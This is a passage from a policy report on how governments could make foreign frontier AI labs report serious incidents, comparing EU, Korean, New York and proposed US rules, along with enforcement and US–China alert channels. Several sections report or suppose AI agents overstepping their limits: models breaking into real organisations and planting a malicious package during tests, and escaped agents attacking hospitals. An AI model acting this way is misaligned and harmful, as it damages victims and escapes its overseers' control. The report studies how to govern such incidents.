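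Months of delay could be dangerous in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. But under the U.S. House text, the order takes effect only "upon service on the frontier developer", and the bill's registration rules do not require a foreign developer to appoint anyone in the United States to receive it.

### The EU's authorised representative

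Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative, in writing, before it places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The representative is a person or company established in the EU. The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so every foreign developer that must report incidents under Article 55 needs a representative.

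The representative checks that the developer has prepared its technical documentation and met its other duties, including incident reporting. It keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market, answers reasoned requests from the AI Office and cooperates with its investigations. The AI Office can deal with the representative instead of the developer. The developer still has the duty to report incidents, although it could pay its representative to file the reports.

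If the representative has reason to think that the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. Suppose a Paris law firm represents a lab in Shanghai, reads in a newspaper that the lab's AI agents have broken into a hospital's computers, and discovers that the lab does not plan to report it. The firm's resignation would alert the AI Office but leave it without an EU address for the lab when it needed one. Legislators could fix this by requiring the old representative to keep accepting papers for the lab until the lab appoints a new one.

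The Act creates no public register of representatives, and no complete list appears to be public, so it is hard to tell how many Chinese developers, for example, have complied. Outsiders can check some labs one at a time, because the European Commission's template for the public summary of a model's training data has a space for the representative's name. OpenAI and Anthropic have Irish subsidiaries, but a subsidiary becomes the representative only if the lab appoints it in writing.

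### South Korea's size triggers

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires foreign companies with no office in the country to appoint a domestic representative only if they meet at least one of three size thresholds. The thresholds are total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $680 million) in the previous year, revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won in that year, and an average of at least 1 million daily Korean users over the last three months of that year. When the law took effect, press reports named OpenAI and Google as companies that met the criteria.

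The representative submits the company's safety results to the science ministry and helps it meet the rules on high-impact AI. If the representative fails to do this, the act treats the failure as the company's own. The act does not require incident reports.

The hypothetical Singaporean company described earlier, which earns nothing and only publishes its model's weights, would meet none of the three tests, even if thousands of Koreans downloaded the model. Size tests make some sense for ordinary consumer rules, which could otherwise burden every small foreign app, but little sense for frontier developers. A commercial agent typically costs hundreds or thousands of dollars a year, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

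### Two Senate proposals for American agents

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has drafted an AI bill titled *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence* ("TRUMP AMERICA AI"). It would require a foreign developer to name an agent for service of process, who accepts legal papers on its behalf, before making a covered product available in the United States. The developer would send the appointment and the agent's written acceptance to the Attorney General and report any change within 15 days. The Attorney General would keep a public registry of agents.

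A foreign developer without an agent could not legally deploy a covered product in the United States, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop the deployment. But the government would first have to serve the developer with court papers abroad, which is the difficulty the agent was supposed to remove.

The draft also requires the agent to be a "permanent resident of the United States". In immigration law, that phrase means a non-citizen with a green card, so the requirement, read literally, could exclude both citizens and the companies that act as agents professionally. Car safety rules use the same phrase but allow an individual, a firm or an American corporation to serve, which is probably what Blackburn intends. An extra clause would remove the ambiguity.

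Blackburn took the idea from the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary describes the same three rules, which require an agent, ban deployment without one, and create a public registry. The Act's definition of an AI system covers almost any software that uses machine learning, so a Danish company with a photo-sorting app would need an American agent. A registry with thousands of such companies would do little to help officials find frontier labs.

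Both proposals would also miss the Norwegian lab from the previous section, which trains its model on rented servers in Virginia but offers nothing to Americans. A rule for frontier developers should therefore require any foreign lab that trains, runs or sells a frontier model in the country to appoint a local agent.

Another rule in the AI LEAD Act applies when a foreign developer is beyond the court's jurisdiction. The company that deploys the developer's product can then be liable for harm to the same extent as the developer. This rule covers lawsuits for damages, but legislators could extend the approach by requiring a local seller to file incident reports. Medical device regulators already do something similar.

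### Cars and medical devices

A foreign manufacturer that offers vehicles for import into the United States must designate an American agent to receive notices and legal papers. If it doesn't, the government can serve the manufacturer by posting the papers in the office of the Secretary of Transportation, so a manufacturer gains little by refusing to name an agent. Congress could extend this rule to AI developers in one sentence, but it should also have the government email the developer, because the Constitution requires notice that is reasonably likely to reach the defendant.

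American car safety law counts a company that imports vehicles for resale as a manufacturer, so the importer must report a safety defect within five working days of identifying it. Since 2000, manufacturers have also had to report recalls abroad of vehicles or equipment similar to those they sell in the United States. Congress added this requirement after Ford replaced faulty Firestone tyres in several other countries without telling the American regulator. The requirement is a useful precedent for making a French AI lab report a model's escape in Paris when Americans use the same model.

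Under US medical device law, a foreign factory that makes devices for the American market must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and name a US agent. The agent must be physically present in the country, so a mailbox or answering service is not enough. The agent answers the FDA's questions and helps it arrange inspections. If the FDA cannot reach the factory quickly, it can give documents to the agent, which legally counts as giving them to the factory.

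The agent does not report accidents. The manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions within 30 days, or within five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm to the public. The importer must report deaths and serious injuries to both the FDA and the manufacturer within 30 days, and malfunctions to the manufacturer alone. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. If a German pacemaker fails and kills a patient in Ohio, the FDA should hear from the hospital and the importer even if the manufacturer does not report the death.

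| Rule | Who must appoint an agent | What the agent does | Who reports incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Non-EU providers of general-purpose models, except some open-source ones | Keeps documents and answers the AI Office | The developer, for models with systemic risk |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Foreign companies with no Korean office that pass a size test | Submits safety results to the ministry | Nobody |
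| Blackburn's draft, registration rules | Foreign developers of covered products | Accepts legal papers | These rules do not cover reporting |
| US car safety law | Foreign manufacturers offering vehicles for import | Accepts notices and legal papers | The manufacturer or importer |
| US medical device law | Foreign factories supplying the American market | Communicates with the FDA and helps arrange inspections | The manufacturer, importer and hospital |

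The nearest equivalent to an importer in AI is a local company that sells access to a foreign lab's model, such as an American cloud service that runs a Chinese open-weight model for its customers. This company may know more about an incident than the lab does, because it has the usage records and receives the complaints, but it would know nothing about an escape from the lab's own offices. When people download the weights directly from a public repository, there is no importer.

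### Registering in New York

A local agent gives the authority an address, but officials also need to know which developers exist. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced on 21 September 2026 that large frontier developers would have to register from November, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). The state has since opened its RAISE Portal. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* says the Department of Financial Services wants large developers to register by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. The Paypers names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register.

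Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the act, the developer must register by filing a disclosure statement. The statement must give its business names, the addresses of its headquarters and each office in the state, its main owners, and three contacts for official inquiries. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if a model changes hands or important details change. The state publishes a list of the developers that have filed, without their contacts.

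The statement lists the people officials can call after an incident. The developer does not have to include which frontier models it has, how much computing it used or where it trains, although the office in charge can require more information. The contacts do not have to live in New York or even in the United States, so a French lab could list three people in Paris. That would help an official with a question, but not one who needed to serve legal papers.

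Officials would probably learn more about unreleased models from the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use than from the registration form. According to the National Law Review, each summary is due within 30 days of the end of the quarter under current guidance.

### Labs that owe reports but do not register

The FRONTIER Act copies most of New York's form but requires renewal every year. It does not require a list of models or an American agent either. Registration would start a year after the bill became law, but the Under Secretary would have to open the channel for incident reports within 180 days. Officials could therefore receive reports for about six months without a register to check them against.

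Under both systems, every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large developers register. When a smaller lab files no report, the authority cannot tell whether it had no incident or failed to report one, and may not know that the lab has to report. The lab may also be unaware of the duty. Infobae and The Paypers both describe New York's incident reporting duty as if it applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

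Officials can find some of these smaller labs through the report that each frontier developer must publish with a new model. But a lab that has not released its model does not yet have to publish a report, so officials may not know it exists.

Every frontier developer should instead send the authority a short notice when it begins a training run that it expects to pass the compute threshold. The notice would give the lab's name, address and contacts and, for a foreign lab, its local agent. The authority could keep the notice confidential until the lab releases the model, since a secretive lab might object to revealing an unannounced project.

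### Cloud providers

A register still relies on developers to come forward. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could identify some that do not.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report, normally within 15 days, any that trained a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. Like the department's later "US person" rule, this rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the 2023 order behind its AI provisions. A Senate bill from December 2024, reproduced by AGORA, would have created one office to oversee cloud providers, advanced chips and frontier models. It defined a covered data centre as one that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, enough in theory to pass 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days.

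A cloud provider knows who rents its chips and for how long. A customer renting 50,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would pass 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days, so a two-month rental of that size would be a strong sign of a frontier developer. The estimate is a ceiling on training compute, because the customer might be serving users instead of training a model. If a customer split the run equally between two providers, each would see only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold. Developers that own their data centres have no outside provider that could notice a large training run.

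Cloud companies can also help after an incident, because victims often complain to the company that owns the attacking computer's internet address. If the Norwegian lab's model attacked a hospital from the lab's cloud servers in Virginia, the hospital would see only an address, but the cloud company could link that address to the lab. The cloud company could not easily tell whether an escaped model, a criminal or a careless employee was responsible.

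Cloud companies receive so many complaints about hacking and spam that a duty to report them all would overwhelm the authority. The duty should apply only to serious intrusions that come from customers renting enough computing power for a frontier model. The provider could first ask the customer for an explanation, then report the intrusion itself unless the customer confirmed within three days that it had already done so or showed that no frontier model was involved.

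### Platforms that host weights

A platform such as Hugging Face records which account uploaded a model, how many times people have downloaded it and which modified versions others have posted. It can contact the uploader, remove the files and warn other users. It cannot see what people do with their copies, and removing the files does not delete those copies.

A host could supply some facts that the original developer lacks. In a memorandum on signing the RAISE Act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the governor accepted that a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated company may describe the limits of its knowledge. The amended act's reporting section does not repeat this assurance, though a developer can hardly report facts it does not have.

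The main risk with hosts is that they will report too much in order to protect themselves. American online services must report child sexual abuse material they become aware of, and the national clearinghouse received more than 36 million reports in 2023. Investigators complain that many of these reports lack the details needed to act. If a platform hosting two million models could be fined for failing to recognise an AI incident, it would probably forward every alarming comment.

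The EU's Digital Services Act sets a narrower rule for hosting providers. They must inform the police when they learn of something that raises suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, but they don't have to search for such crimes. An AI rule could similarly require hosts to pass on credible evidence of deaths, serious injuries or major intrusions, and otherwise only to forward complaints to the developer.

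### Outside evaluators and the Irregular tests

Outside evaluators may see incidents before the developer does. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Mythos 5 also placed a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had worked on the tests with Irregular, a security firm that evaluates AI models.

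Each party could see a different part of these incidents.

| Party | What it could probably see | What it probably could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The models, their safeguards and any records of their actions | The damage inside other organisations |
| Irregular | The test's design and whatever part of the setup it controlled | How Anthropic trained the models or used them elsewhere |
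| PyPI | The account that uploaded the package and the number of downloads | That an AI model was behind the account |
| The victims | Strange activity on their own systems | Whose model caused it |

Anthropic was the right company to report because it was best placed to connect the model to the harm and was the only one of these parties covered by California's reporting duty. It probably was not required to report this incident, since California's definition mostly requires bodily injury or much greater damage. It might also have been unclear whether the incident counted as "loss of control" under the FRONTIER Act. If a badly configured test directed a model at a real company, the model's developer could argue that the model had followed instructions and that the mistake was human.

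Irregular, as an outside tester, had no reporting duty under the state laws. The FRONTIER Act would put duties on some evaluators, but not for incidents like these. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the licensed organisations that assess very large developers would have to tell the government within seven days if they decide that an earlier favourable assessment no longer holds, and refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. A break-in with modest losses might trigger neither duty. An ordinary testing contractor would have these duties only if it worked as a subcontractor for a licensed organisation, and only for its part of the work.

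An evaluator should have to tell the developer about a suspected incident at once and keep the records. If the developer does not confirm within 72 hours that it has filed a report, the evaluator should file one itself. When a faulty setup causes a test to go wrong, each company has a reason to blame the other, so it helps to have an account from both.

Developers hire evaluators and can stop hiring them, and their contracts usually require confidentiality. The law would therefore have to override those contracts for incident reports and protect evaluators from lawsuits for filing them. Even then, some labs might give outsiders less access or do more testing themselves, and outside testing finds problems that a lab misses. Having evaluators raise incidents with the developer first should reduce this risk.

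### Victims and the public

Victims should not have a duty to report AI incidents, because they usually cannot tell that an AI model was involved and may not notice the attack at all, as in the Medicare breach. Requiring developers to inform the victims they can identify would help more.

New York's law lets the public report suspected incidents to the state, as WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* notes, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same nationally. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, the authority must review reports from developers but "may" review others. A cloud company's warning about an unregistered lab could therefore go unread. Officials should also have to review reports from cloud providers, hosts and evaluators, since these may be the only notice they get.

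If everyone involved in the Irregular tests had reported, the authority could have received 21 reports: one each from Anthropic, Irregular and PyPI, three from the organisations, and 15 from the owners of the affected systems, assuming each system had a different owner. Officials could give the incident a number when the first report arrives and let the other parties add to that file. To reduce duplication between governments, New York, like California, can accept compliance with a designated federal rule, but in New York the developer must send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time.

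Defensive reports are harder to prevent because they come from fear of penalties. Parties other than the developer should have to report only when they have actual knowledge of a serious event. They should not have to monitor customers, and they should not be penalised for an honest misjudgement.

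## When a foreign developer does not report

A domestic developer that conceals an incident risks fines and the anger of officials it deals with every week, but a foreign developer may risk neither. Whether a foreign developer reports depends largely on what it wants from the country concerned, because the government can withhold it.

### Fines and the difficulty of collecting them

The EU can impose much larger fines than the American states. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. New York could seek $1 million from the same company for a first failure to report, and fines of $1 million a day under the FRONTIER Act would take 600 days to reach the EU's maximum.

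These fines matter only if the government can collect them. Courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties, so a Chinese court would not collect a fine for New York. The authority has to find assets that the lab owns within the authority's own territory. Besides an office or a bank account, these can include money that a local company owes the lab. If an American app store owes a foreign lab $3 million in subscription payments, a court may be able to order the store to pay the government instead.

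A lab that only releases free model weights has no such income and could ignore a fine for years. An unpaid judgment might cause trouble later, for example if the lab wanted to open an American office or sell shares in New York, but that possibility gives it little reason to file a report within 72 hours.

### Closing the market

A lab with many customers in a country would lose more from being shut out of that market than from most fines. Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General could seek an injunction ordering a developer to comply. But the bill does not make the right to operate depend on reporting. A large developer needs a current registration to deploy a frontier model, and it keeps that registration even if it hides an incident.

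The bill's emergency power does not fill this gap. The Office of Rep. Trahan says the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination, or for 90 days after a written finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones would be crimes. A missing report about a past incident does not show that a catastrophe is imminent, so the Secretary could not use the power simply to punish a developer for failing to report.

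Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. A lab with no European assets might ignore both the request and the fine.

Governments can get round this by giving orders to local companies instead. The American law of 2024 on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, set penalties for app stores and hosting companies of up to $5,000 for each American user they continued to serve. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was $850 billion. Apple and Google removed the app in January 2025, just before the law took effect, and restored it in February after the government assured them that it would not enforce the law. The Supreme Court had upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), but because of national security concerns particular to TikTok,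 so a ban based on one late report would be harder to defend.

### Cutting off chips and cloud services

A government can also restrict what a lab buys. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes a bill by Representative Bill Huizenga about companies in China and Russia that improperly copy American models. The bill would require the government to consider putting them on the Commerce Department's blacklist, which restricts what American companies can export to them, or imposing sanctions under a 1977 emergency powers law. Congress could write a similar rule for labs that conceal serious incidents.

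The threat works only on a lab that can still buy the chips and believes that reporting will protect its supply. Zhipu (Z.ai) has been on the blacklist since January 2025 and has kept releasing models. The United States restricts chip sales to China mainly to slow Chinese AI development, so it could hardly promise to lift the restrictions for a lab that reports promptly. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

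Cloud providers are a better target for enforcement in some cases. An order to stop renting servers to the Norwegian lab in the earlier example would halt the lab's work within hours.

| Sanction | Maximum | Effect on a lab with no local assets |
|---|---|---|
| California fine | $1 million per violation, large developers only | Very little |
| New York fine | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | Very little |
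| FRONTIER Act fine | $1 million per violation per day | Little, unless the lab plans to enter the market |
| EU fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Little, unless the lab plans to enter the market |
| Ban on offering the service | Lost sales and users | Strong if the lab wants local customers |
| Removal from app stores | Fewer new mobile users | Moderate, since the website may stay open |
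| Blacklisting for chips | Less computing power for training | Strong if the lab still depends on American chips |
| Loss of cloud services | Interrupted training or service | Strong if the lab rents servers in the territory |

Governments should use milder sanctions first. If a government cut off a lab's chips over a late report, it would have no stronger sanction left to threaten when the lab concealed something worse.

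### Italy's order against DeepSeek

In January 2025, the Italian data protection authority (the Garante) tried to hold the foreign AI company DeepSeek to account. DeepSeek's chatbot had just become popular worldwide. Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* says that Altroconsumo, an Italian consumer group, complained to the authority about serious breaches of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

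On 28 January the Garante wrote to the two Chinese companies behind the service. It gave them 20 days to say which personal data they collected, where the data came from, why and on what legal basis they used it, and whether they stored it in China.

The companies answered the next day. According to the Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), they said that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to. They had removed the app from Italian app stores and claimed that the GDPR did not apply to them.

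When the Garante checked on 30 January, the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked. DeepSeek was limiting new registrations, which it blamed on large-scale attacks, but existing users could log in normally. The Garante concluded that the companies "unquestionably" offered the service to people in Italy, which is enough for the GDPR to apply to a company outside the EU. It found that they had failed to cooperate properly, explain adequately how they used data or appoint an EU representative, among other breaches.

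The same day, two days after its first letter, the authority ordered them to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. If they disobeyed, they risked criminal penalties and fines. The authority also opened a fuller investigation.

DeepSeek itself had removed the app from the Italian stores before the order, and the order did not keep the service out of Italy permanently. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened a separate case over whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false. DeepSeek had told another Italian regulator that it was not in the Italian market, but within a year it was negotiating with the competition authority about how to treat Italian users. The authority closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings.

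Other regulators tried to pressure DeepSeek. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported its app to Apple and Google as illegal content, leaving them to decide whether to remove it. South Korea had more success. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February 2025, appointed a local agent, and resumed downloads in April after changing some of its practices. A company that wants access to a market will often accept its rules, but may first test whether the regulator will enforce them.

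### Why a ban does not recall the weights

The Italian order covered DeepSeek's service, a website and app that sent users' data to the company's computers, but not the model itself. *Italian data protection authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* (datenschutz notizen) notes that anyone could freely use and modify the model and its code.

DeepSeek had published the weights of R1, its reasoning model, on 20 January, ten days before the order. R1 has 671 billion parameters and takes up roughly 700 gigabytes. A full copy takes about an hour and a half to download at one gigabit per second. The copy works without contacting DeepSeek, so neither DeepSeek nor a regulator can switch it off remotely. By the day of the order, Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 through their own cloud services.

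Even if a regulator ordered a repository to delete the files, people could upload their copies elsewhere under another name. A country could make possession illegal, but enforcing the ban would require searching private computers for files that fit on an ordinary hard drive.

The copies mattered little to the Garante, because if an Italian company runs R1 on its own servers, no personal data goes to China and most of the authority's complaint no longer applies. But for an authority worried about dangerous models, the copies are most of the problem. If a lab conceals that its open-weight model helps people attack hospitals, excluding the lab from the market punishes it, but people can still use the model.

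### From data protection to incident reporting

The Garante proved that DeepSeek was in the market by opening its website, and the AI Office could do the same with a foreign lab. It could also act as quickly, provided it can make a provisional order before it finishes investigating. The AI Office would have one advantage over the Garante, because the Commission alone enforces the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Under the GDPR, each national authority could act against DeepSeek separately because it had no main office in the EU, so its app could be blocked in Italy but stay available in Germany.

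A missing incident report is much harder for regulators to detect than a bad privacy policy. Italy's Garante could read DeepSeek's policy online and see that it was only in English, but it could not learn from a lab's website that the lab's agents had escaped. An authority enforcing a reporting duty therefore needs a tip from a victim, cloud company or former employee to start an investigation, and then the power to demand records. The European Commission has this power under Article 91 of the AI Act, and can fine providers that refuse or give misleading answers.

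### When the law at home forbids a report

A foreign lab may want to report an incident but be legally unable to. Suppose a lab in Shanghai discovers that its agent has escaped through an unknown flaw in a widely used program and broken into an American company. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. It is unclear whether an American AI safety office would count as such a body, but the lab's lawyers would probably worry that it does if it can start proceedings for million-dollar penalties.

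A second Chinese rule, in force since 2021, bars companies from giving details of an unpublished software vulnerability to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The lab could warn the American firm that wrote the program about the flaw, but not the American government.

The problem affects American firms as well as Chinese ones. An American lab that loses control of a model during classified work for the Pentagon could not describe the event to EU regulators.

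American courts do not treat foreign secrecy laws as a complete excuse. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a French law against disclosure did not stop American courts from ordering French companies to produce evidence, though judges should weigh both countries' interests. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), it held that courts should not dismiss a company's case for failing to produce documents if Swiss law prohibited the disclosure and the company had tried in good faith to comply. By analogy, the Shanghai lab would probably still breach an American reporting duty, but it could ask for a lighter penalty.

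The FRONTIER Act does not deal with the conflict. It lets developers redact published documents to comply with "Federal or State law" but does not mention foreign law, and its section on incident reports has no exceptions.

Congress could split the report into a short notice and a detailed account. Every lab would have to send the notice on time, giving its name, the date, whether the incident was over and whom to contact. If the law of its home country barred it from giving further details, the lab would have to identify that law, apply for permission to disclose them and report the answer. The notice requirement should have no exceptions, because otherwise a government could exempt its labs by passing a secrecy law. Some labs would still be legally barred at home from sending even the notice, and a court could take this into account when setting the penalty.

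### What Chinese developers must report at home

China's 2023 rules on generative AI set no deadline for reporting illegal content. Reports go to "the relevant departments in charge", as translated by Convergence Analysis (2024), an AI policy research group. A separate regulation on synthetic media, such as fake video, requires providers to keep records and report illegal content to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and to other authorities.

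Cybersecurity rules come closer to covering an escaped model and set much shorter reporting deadlines. Convergence Analysis describes a December 2023 draft that gave companies one hour to report serious incidents, including those that caused direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $694,000) or affected the life and work of more than 10% of a city's population. The CAC's final measures, which took effect in November 2025, keep the one-hour deadline for operators of critical infrastructure but give most other network operators four hours to tell the CAC's provincial office.

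| Event at a Chinese lab | Report to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot produces illegal content | CAC and other departments | None stated |
| Hackers cause serious damage to the lab's network | Provincial office of the CAC | 4 hours |
| The lab finds a security flaw in its own product | Industry ministry | 2 days |
| An agent escapes and damages a foreign company's network | Unclear | Unclear |

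The last row resembles the Hugging Face incident. The cybersecurity measures mainly concern damage to an operator's own network, so a Chinese lab could argue that it had nothing to report because the victim was a foreign company. Even if the measures do not require a report, the lab would be unwise to hide such an event from Beijing. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had set up a 24-hour protocol, with named contacts, for communicating with government agencies about particular risks.

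All these reports go to Chinese authorities, and the rules do not require officials to pass them on. If the lab in Shanghai told the CAC within four hours that its agent had broken into an American hospital, the hospital would learn of it only if Chinese officials chose to tell the US government.

### Sharing between governments

Governments could reduce the need for foreign reporting duties by passing reports to each other. Each lab would then deal mainly with officials in its own country, which would also avoid most conflicts with secrecy law.

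Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act already allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in countries that have signed confidentiality arrangements with them. Arnold and Llerena think American officials could learn a good deal this way, because the EU's AI Office will receive reports that no American law requires. But the article does not require sharing, and each arrangement takes time to negotiate.

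Sharing in the other direction may be harder. Arnold and Llerena note that some American state laws restrict what agencies can do with companies' assessments of their internal use of AI, so an Illinois agency could be unable to pass on a warning. The FRONTIER Act limits access to incident reports to those with a "need to know", which does not clearly include a regulator in Brussels. The bill should say whether the Under Secretary may inform allies.

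The United States and China agreed on a narrower arrangement at a summit in September 2026. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI), while the Chinese version referred to AI. The two sides also set up a dialogue, with the next exchange due in November.

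There has been little visible progress since then. On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that the channel would let the countries alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

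The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described a vaguer call by Xi for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Neither government has published terms, so it is unclear whether the guardrails include any duty to send an alert.

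Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, identifies a more basic obstacle in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Both governments would first need to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. He expects an agent's unauthorised access to the other country's websites to be one trigger for an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects alerts to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the victim had been Chinese, the Medicare breach would have led to an alert under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's.

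The channel therefore cannot replace domestic duties. The United States cannot warn China about an incident that an American lab never reported, and as of December 2026 it has no federal law requiring such reports. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It calls for coordinated incident reporting, and its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and several Western universities. This suggests some support for the idea among Chinese companies, although the report does not state their official positions.

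In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an AI incident, including the harm, the people affected and the system involved. If governments adopted it, a lab could prepare one report for several countries, and officials could compare incidents using the same definitions. But the framework is voluntary and does not require anyone to report incidents or share reports. China is not an OECD member but could still use the same criteria.

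### Reasons to cover foreign labs

The simplest reason to cover foreign labs is that the danger does not depend on where a lab is based. A hospital suffers the same damage whether the agent that shut down its computers came from San Francisco or Shanghai. Opponents can reply that foreign labs may be less likely to report, and that a duty is useful only if reports arrive. That is a good reason not to expect much from the most isolated labs, but many foreign labs have business ties to the United States. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, and any lab that sells access to American businesses has contracts it could lose.

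A second reason to cover foreign labs is fairness to competitors. If only domestic labs have to report, their foreign rivals look safer than they are. The best objection is that a rule covering every lab would still treat them unequally in practice, because only the honest ones would report. But exempting every foreign lab would make this worse by excusing those that would have complied.

A duty limited to domestic companies might also encourage them to move abroad, but this argument is weak for incident reporting alone, because a report costs too little for a frontier lab to relocate to avoid it. The argument is stronger when the same definition of a developer also triggers audits and heavy fines, though even then a company could move a training run to a foreign subsidiary for less than it would cost to move its staff.

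### Reasons to leave them out

A reporting duty is useful even if the government never collects a fine from a foreign developer that ignores it. Cooperative labs know what to report and where to send it, and the government has a legal basis for acting against a lab's local sellers. The duty would also already be in place if other foreign developers, perhaps in France or South Korea, train their first frontier model. Critics can still call the duty symbolic, and if a Chinese lab ignores it and nothing happens, other companies may conclude that the authority is weak.

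A lab might also leave the market, though more to escape costly duties such as audits than to avoid filing reports. With an effects hook, the lab would again have to report if its model caused serious harm in the country, but a penalty would be harder to collect once the lab had left.

Retaliation is a more serious worry. China could respond to an American reporting duty by imposing its own on American labs. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so a Chinese duty would mostly concern agents that broke into Chinese systems, and both countries would benefit from prompt warnings about those. Beijing could also retaliate through trade, where relations are fragile. *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) cites analysts who said new American chip curbs would test the détente. The best protection is to apply the same rule to every lab, American or foreign, and keep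 it separate from measures meant to hold China back. A reporting law that named Chinese companies would look like another such measure.

The hardest objection to answer is that, if every country requires reports from foreign labs, an American lab may have to tell Beijing about its unreleased models, stolen weights and failed safeguards. A Chinese lab would reasonably have the same fear about Washington, because the FRONTIER Act does not expressly stop intelligence agencies with a "need to know" from using what the lab reports. Triolo thinks the US–China channel's durability will depend on how both sides protect sensitive information.

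Governments could ask foreign labs for less information. The authority receiving the report needs to know that an incident happened, whether it is continuing and what local victims should do. It rarely needs the lab's training methods or security plans, which the lab could give only to its home government. Theft is harder because a rival state could learn from even a one-line notice that a copy of the model is circulating. A country could require foreign labs to report theft only when the stolen model poses a specific danger to people there, and leave other thefts for governments to handle between themselves. The country would lose some early warnings, but labs would have less reason to conceal incidents in which local victims need help.
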